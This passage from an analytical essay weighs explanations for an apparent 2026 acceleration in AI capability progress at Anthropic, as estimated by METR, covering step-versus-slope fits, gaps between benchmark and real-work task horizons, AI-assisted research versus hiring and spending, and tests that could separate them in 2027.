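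A simplified fit shows how a step would have affected METR's estimate. The line rises 13.6 points a year until it bends in October 2025, and the new slope is the one that best fits the later models. With Mythos Preview alone, the new slope is about 2.0 times the old one. Adding three models in July, September and October 2026, each 5.8 points above the old line, lowers the ratio to about 1.5 because the same gap is spread over a longer time.

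Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the document Anthropic published with its model Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. thezvi claims that these models rule out a single step. According to Brinsa, METR concluded only that they made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump. METR's weaker conclusion seems about right, because the difference between 1.7 and METR's 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty, and somebody could still propose a second step in the summer. With enough steps, though, that explanation would be practically the same as a steeper slope.

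### Well-specified tasks and messy work

The acceleration might also be real but narrow. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR itself warns the acceleration may apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Developers can train models on such tasks, so one would expect the fastest gains there. This possibility is compatible with the other explanations, because AI-assisted research or higher spending could have produced gains mostly on these tasks.

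Naam makes the most detailed case that benchmark gains carry over poorly to real work. He uses data from OpenAI (published in September and November 2026) and Google (published with its Gemini Argon model) on how often AI succeeds at tasks of different lengths inside each company. By his reading, the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the AI's tools.

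Naam compares these lengths with the 80% time horizons that the models' ECI scores imply, which are about 9 hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and about 6 hours for Google (41 times as long). He calls the popular charts "wrong" as descriptions of the real world, though possibly correct about their benchmarks.

Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and as Naam acknowledges, an expert in the relevant field may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's and Google's times are for such experts, adjusting by the full factor of ten would shrink the gaps to 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold. At one doubling every 131 days, these gaps are still substantial, equal to seven to nine months of progress.

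The choice of 80% also makes the numbers look low. On METR's logistic curve, the 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times the 80% horizon, where β is the curve's steepness. If the 80% horizon is 16 minutes, the 50% horizon is about an hour when β is 1 and more than four hours when β is 0.5. A model with many careless failures on short tasks can have a very short 80% horizon and still complete a good share of long tasks.

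More importantly, we can't tell from a low level whether progress is accelerating. If real tasks were always 33 times harder than benchmark tasks of the same length, the horizon on real tasks would be much shorter but would double just as often. Naam's evidence on growth is therefore more relevant than his headline figures. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts he examines implied. We would expect this if benchmark gains don't carry over well.

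The data still cover only a few months at one company. The mix of tasks may also have changed, because researchers tend to give harder work to a model they have learned to trust, which lowers its success rate even while it improves. Naam's adjustment for impossible tasks wouldn't correct for that. Naam also points out that the data aren't from Anthropic, which he criticises for publishing less than OpenAI.

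Short horizons also don't contradict the claim that AI speeds up research. Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration comes mainly from AI assistance rather than from work AI does entirely by itself. A tool that reliably finishes 15-minute tasks can save a lot of time for a researcher who has dozens of them. METR also mentions signs that the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, so it could be understating recent growth rather than overstating it.

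### Which explanations combine

Most of these explanations can be true together. A slow start at Anthropic would inflate the ratio, catching up would add to growth early in the period, and hiring and AI assistance would both speed up research. The single step is the exception because growth would then have returned to the old rate, and the unreleased models make that unlikely.

If the pooled estimate of 1.4 is right, a slow baseline or catching up accounts for a factor of about 1.36, leaving only 1.4 for everything else, including AI. AI then can't have multiplied the pace by 1.6, as METR's 80% implies. Keeping the 80% requires trusting Anthropic's own baseline or having other evidence about AI's effect. METR may well have such evidence in the material Anthropic redacted, but readers can't evaluate it.

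AI-assisted research is the best-supported single cause of the pace in October 2026. It has a described mechanism, METR named it as a possibility in May, and growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up. Evaluators who had expected little acceleration also attributed most of it to AI after seeing the internal data. It is much less clear that AI caused most of the extra progress over the whole year. We can be fairly confident that AI contributed substantially, but METR itself treats its 80% figure as a guess.

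### What could separate them in 2027

Another year of AECI scores for Anthropic's best models, including unreleased ones, would distinguish between some of the explanations. If the speed-up came from catching up or from a single step, the index should rise by about 14 points between October 2026 and October 2027. If the present pace is Anthropic's normal one after a slow start, the index should rise by about 26. The interval around METR's estimate of 1.9 runs from about 20 to 38 points a year, so a result near 14 would be hard to dismiss as noise. But many of the benchmarks are nearly saturated, so Anthropic or METR should choose harder ones before the new models exist.

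A rise of 26 points would not distinguish AI assistance from higher spending. Separating the two requires a period in which one changes much more than the other. Anthropic could publish the date on which each new model reached its staff, along with headcount and spending on experiments. If progress repeatedly sped up after strong models arrived, while hiring and spending grew at their usual rates, AI assistance would be the better explanation. Imas and Garicano's account would be better supported if progress followed hiring and spending instead.

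The AI account also leads to a riskier prediction. Thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it isn't confident about this. If Claude's role grows that much and nothing else holds research back, progress should become clearly faster than it is now. If the index is still rising by only 26 points a year, supporters could reply that research has become harder, but for that reply to be credible, they would have to say now how much harder they expect it to become.
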